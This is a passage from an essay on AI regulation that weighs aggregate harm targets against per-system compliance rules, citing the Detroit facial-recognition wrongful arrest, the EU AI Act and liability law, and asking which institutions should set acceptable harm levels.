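In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, because facial recognition software had matched blurred security footage to an old driving licence photo. Williams was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the city settled in 2024, paid 300,000 dollars and barred its police from arresting anyone based only on a facial recognition match.

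If such software had cut wrongful arrests across the country from 100 a year to 40, that would be a real achievement, but it wouldn't justify what the police did to Williams. A right protects a particular person against particular people, and benefits to strangers don't compensate that person for a violation. The same is true when a bank denies someone credit because of race. Kaminski warns that judging harm in aggregate can lead regulators to dismiss even immense harm to individuals if the collective benefits are large enough.

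No one can reasonably demand software that never makes mistakes, since people make them too and a country still needs police and banks. But they can demand that whoever uses the system takes proper care, gives reasons, corrects errors and pays for the damage. An aggregate target is compatible with all of these demands. Sweden has a limit of 133 road deaths, but a driver who kills someone through recklessness still goes to court even if the total is below that limit.

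Few people object to tradable permits that let factories emit carbon dioxide, because a tonne of it doesn't violate any particular person's rights. But a permit for wrongful arrests or discriminatory refusals would let a police force or bank buy permission to wrong somebody. A government could still count these harms and try to reduce the total, but it shouldn't issue tradable permits for them.

### The case for checking each system

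The Detroit case also shows an advantage of per-system compliance. A police officer knows before acting how to obey a rule against arresting someone on a match alone. Officers couldn't obey a national limit of 40 wrongful arrests in the same way, because they wouldn't know whether the next mistake would exceed it.

Another problem is timing, because a conformity assessment happens before anyone uses the system, while an aggregate figure gets worse only after people have been harmed. The delay may be tolerable when someone is refused a loan, since the bank can reconsider, but a correction next year comes too late for someone whose cancer was missed or who spent a week in jail.

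Rules for each system also help an injured person find someone to hold responsible, which a national total of AI's effects does not. The documents and logs that the EU AI Act requires can serve as evidence, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes that evidence easier to use. If a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question, the court presumes it was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

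In practice, the approach often delivers less than this. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not refused loans. Kaminski points out that AI rules of this type are mostly meant to fix the technology and seldom compensate its victims. The 2021 draft of the AI Act gave individuals no rights, which Kaminski calls odd for a law meant largely to protect human rights. The final Act added a right to complain to an authority and, for some important decisions, a right to an explanation, but it did not add a right to compensation.

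Ordinary lawsuits only partly fill the gap, because the harm is often small, hard to trace or not physical. A good applicant whom every employer's tool rejects has no obvious defendant to sue, though the harm may be worse than many that reach court.

A rule can also be impossible to follow or aim at the wrong thing. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask whether companies can comply with each proposal and whether compliance would reduce the harm much. Companies can't comply with a duty to watermark AI-written text if no watermark is reliable. For fairness rules, it is harder to tell whether compliance would reduce harm, because definitions of fairness can conflict, as they did in the earlier proof about lending. Guha and colleagues also worry that licensing protects established companies from competition. Mehta has the same concern about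 any rules that only large laboratories can afford to follow.

### Who may choose the acceptable level

With every aggregate target, a government accepts some number of deaths, losses or wrongful refusals for now. Kaminski warns that regulating risk tends to present political decisions as technical ones, and this is especially true of precise numerical limits.

Three kinds of institution have chosen such numbers. The US Congress wrote the limit on sulphur dioxide into law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an expert agency, chose its own safety goals for reactors. The Bank of England adjusts banks' capital buffers within powers Parliament gave it.

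| | Legislature | Expert agency | Central-bank-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can voters remove the people who decide? | Yes | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| How fast can it change the level? | Usually in years | In months or years | In weeks or months |
| What does it know about the technology? | Little, without advisers | A lot, if it can hire | A lot, if it can hire |
| Main danger | The level stays put when the evidence changes | The industry gains too much influence | A political choice passes for a technical one |

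A legislature has the best claim to decide how much harm one group should bear for another's benefit, but it is slow. When later research showed that the fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were deadlier than Congress had assumed, the environmental agency couldn't lower the emissions cap on its own, because Congress had written it into the statute.

An expert agency can move faster, but it often needs the industry's data and staff. Mehta suggests making officials wait before taking jobs at laboratories, publishing their private meetings with companies, and employing enough technical experts to check the laboratories' claims. Mehta also warns that the regulator itself could abuse its power, a danger most proposals ignore. A government could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, or punish a laboratory that had fallen out of political favour. Limits on how officials may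 use the data, court appeals, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them would reduce this risk.

Central banks are only partly independent. The British government sets the 2 percent inflation target, and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. Parliament writes the objectives for bank supervision. The Bank of England's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains Britain's final rules on the output floor, justifies them partly by a duty to promote competition. It also mentions a 2023 law that added growth and international competitiveness to the supervisor's objectives.

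This division of labour would suit AI well. The legislature would set the permitted level of harm, name the groups that need sub-targets and specify what happens when a target is missed. An independent body would measure the harm and could tighten the rules between votes, within limits set by law and with published reasons. It should not be able to raise the permitted level by itself. The people most likely to suffer would also need help to take part because, as Kaminski notes, organising many individuals is expensive, while companies already employ lobbyists.

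### Which rules should apply whatever the total

Companies game per-system rules too, as the German banks did, so gaming alone is not a reason to keep minimum per-system rules alongside an aggregate target. Independent counting, audits and conservative default estimates are better ways to deal with gaming.

Unequal harm is a partial reason to keep assessing individual systems. Sub-targets can protect large groups, but the figures for small groups fluctuate too much for this to work. Before a lender uses a new tool, an assessor can test it on a few thousand past applications from a small group, which may reveal a fault years before national statistics would. This test is useful even if the country never sets a sub-target for that group.

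Answering the rights objection requires minimum protections in every case. People need protection from careless arrests and discriminatory refusals whether the national total is rising or falling, and a company shouldn't be able to defend itself by saying the country met its target. The protections should include at least testing before use, records of who made the decision, an explanation, a review by someone with the power to reverse it, and compensation for damage.

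Such a floor will sometimes make the total worse. In the lending example, the new software would fail a rule that no tool may wrongly refuse more than 1.5 percent of any group. If the developers need a year to fix it and lenders keep using the old software meanwhile, 1,000 minority applicants get loans that the new software would have denied, but 3,000 majority applicants miss out on loans it would have approved. A legislature that wants the floor should be willing to defend that trade-off in public.
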